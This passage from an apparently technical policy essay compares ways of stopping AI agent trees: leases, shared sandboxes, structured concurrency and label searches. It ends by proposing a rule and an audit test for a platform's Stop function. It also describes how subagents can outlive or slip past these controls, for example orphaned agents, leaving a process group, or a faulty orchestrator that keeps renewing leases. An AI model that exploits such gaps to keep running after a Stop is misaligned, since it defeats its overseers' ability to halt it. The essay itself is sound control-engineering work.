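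When a parent agent is stopped deliberately, it is therefore reasonable to stop its child agents by default, provided that the platform respects exceptions approved at launch and gives agents time to clean up. The case for doing the same after every crash or normal finish is much weaker.

### Leases

A lease is permission to run that expires unless renewed. OpenAI proposed a slow version, in which an agent stops when its time runs out and resumes only after a person reviews its work and reauthorises it. A platform could also renew leases automatically every minute or so.

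Leases can stop agents that the platform can't contact. If a machine loses its connection, a stop request won't reach it, but its agents' leases still expire. Something other than the agent has to enforce the expiry, such as a program on the machine that kills the agent's container.

How quickly the agents stop depends on who renews their leases. Suppose each lease lasts T seconds and each parent renews only its children's leases. In the worst case, the orchestrator stops right after renewing a child's lease, and the child keeps running for T seconds. Just before its lease expires, the child renews the lease of its own child, which can run for another T seconds. An agent d levels below the orchestrator may therefore run for up to d × T seconds after the orchestrator stops. If the orchestrator, or a service acting for it, renews every lease directly, the limit is T seconds at every level.

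| Levels below the orchestrator | Longest run with 60-second leases, renewed by each parent | Longest run with 60-second leases, renewed from the top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 3 | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| 4 | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| 5 | 5 minutes | 1 minute |

Renewing leases from the top puts more load on one component. If OpenClaw's default limits allowed 3,905 agents below one orchestrator, renewing each lease once a minute would take about 65 renewals a second. Renewing every 20 seconds, so that one lost message doesn't stop a healthy agent, would take about 195 a second.

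Another option is to let parents renew their children's leases, but never past the end of their own. Every lease in the tree would then expire within T seconds of the orchestrator's last renewal. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* similarly doesn't let a delegated lifetime exceed the parent's without independent authority.

This option requires more frequent renewals in deep trees. If leases last T seconds and each parent renews every r seconds, an extension can take up to r seconds to pass down each level. An agent d levels down may have only T − d × r seconds left before its next renewal. With 60-second leases and five levels, parents have to renew more often than every 12 seconds, or the leases of healthy agents at the bottom could expire.

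A faulty orchestrator might keep renewing its subagents' leases, so the platform must be able to refuse renewals after a user presses Stop. With 60-second leases, a two-minute network outage could stop every agent in a healthy tree. Longer leases would keep those agents running through the outage but would also give orphaned agents more time to run. When a lease expires, that also doesn't cancel work that an outside service has already accepted.

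Leases can replace part of the ownership graph. To stop a whole tree, the platform only needs to record each agent's top-level orchestrator. To stop one branch and keep the rest running, it also needs to record the links between parents and children.

### Containment, code structure and labels

A platform can run an orchestrator and all its subagents in one sandbox and stop them by destroying the sandbox. This also stops agents launched from a shell, even if the platform never recorded them. A deadline, such as Agent Sandbox's shutdown time, can serve as a backup. A process group on a single machine contains agents less securely, because a program can leave its group.

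Containment doesn't cover agents on other machines or at other companies. Deleting a sandbox also stops everything inside it, so a user can't keep one long job or a shared subagent without moving it out first. Giving every agent its own sandbox solves that problem, but the platform then needs a record of which sandboxes belong together.

Developers can also write the orchestrator's code so that its subagents can't outlive it. In structured concurrency, a way of organising programs that do several things at once, a section of code can't finish until every task it started has finished. If one task fails, the program normally cancels the others and waits for them to stop. This prevents the common mistake of starting a task and forgetting about it.

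The guarantee applies only within the program. If the program crashes, subagents running as separate processes or on other machines can survive. Cancellation also works only on tasks that can be interrupted, and Khan's tests show that tools running on worker threads often can't be. Developers who want a subagent to continue after its orchestrator finishes have to start it outside this structure.

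Searching by label is the simplest alternative. The platform attaches the orchestrator's ID to every agent in the tree and searches for that ID when someone presses Stop. The search works after the orchestrator has crashed and needs no chain of parent links. But if anyone can edit the labels, the search can miss agents or find the wrong ones, as happened with overlapping selectors in Kubernetes. A label that only the platform can write is already a simple ownership record.

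The table compares the methods on the situations that cause most of the trouble.

| Method | Orchestrator has crashed | Subagent launched from a shell | Machine can't be reached | One subagent should continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership graph | Works | Works only if the platform has recorded the container | Reports the subagent as unknown | Works, through a policy or another parent |
| Leases | Work after a delay | Work only if the subagent needs a lease to run | Work if the machine enforces them | Work if someone else renews the lease |
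| One shared sandbox | Works | Works | Works only with a deadline that the machine enforces | Fails unless someone moves the subagent out first |
| Structured concurrency | Fails for separate processes | Fails unless the code waits for the command | Fails | Fails unless the subagent starts outside the structure |
| Search by label | Works | Works only if the subagent inherits the label | Fails | Works only with an additional label |

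An ownership graph handles exceptions best, but it depends on agents being registered and reachable. Sandboxes catch local launches that the graph misses, and leases stop agents that the platform can't contact. A platform that needs to stop agents reliably should therefore combine all three.

### What a rule could require

A rule could require platforms to keep an ownership graph, or require the result the graph is meant to produce. Under the second approach, a platform would have to tell the user within a stated time which agents had stopped, which were still running and which it couldn't check. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* includes a similar time limit for revoking permissions, and people have to step in if the system exceeds it.

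A small coding tool that runs everything in one container could meet such a rule by killing the container, so its developers wouldn't need to build a graph. A platform that spreads agents over several machines, shares them between orchestrators or lets them outlive their parents would find it hard to produce the list without one. Requiring the result would therefore mainly lead developers to build graphs for the platforms that need them.

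Regulators or outside auditors could also test the result directly. They could start an orchestrator with a known set of subagents, including one launched from a shell and one on a machine that they then disconnect. After pressing Stop, they would compare the platform's report with what was still running. A platform would pass if it stopped every agent it could reach and listed the disconnected one as unknown.
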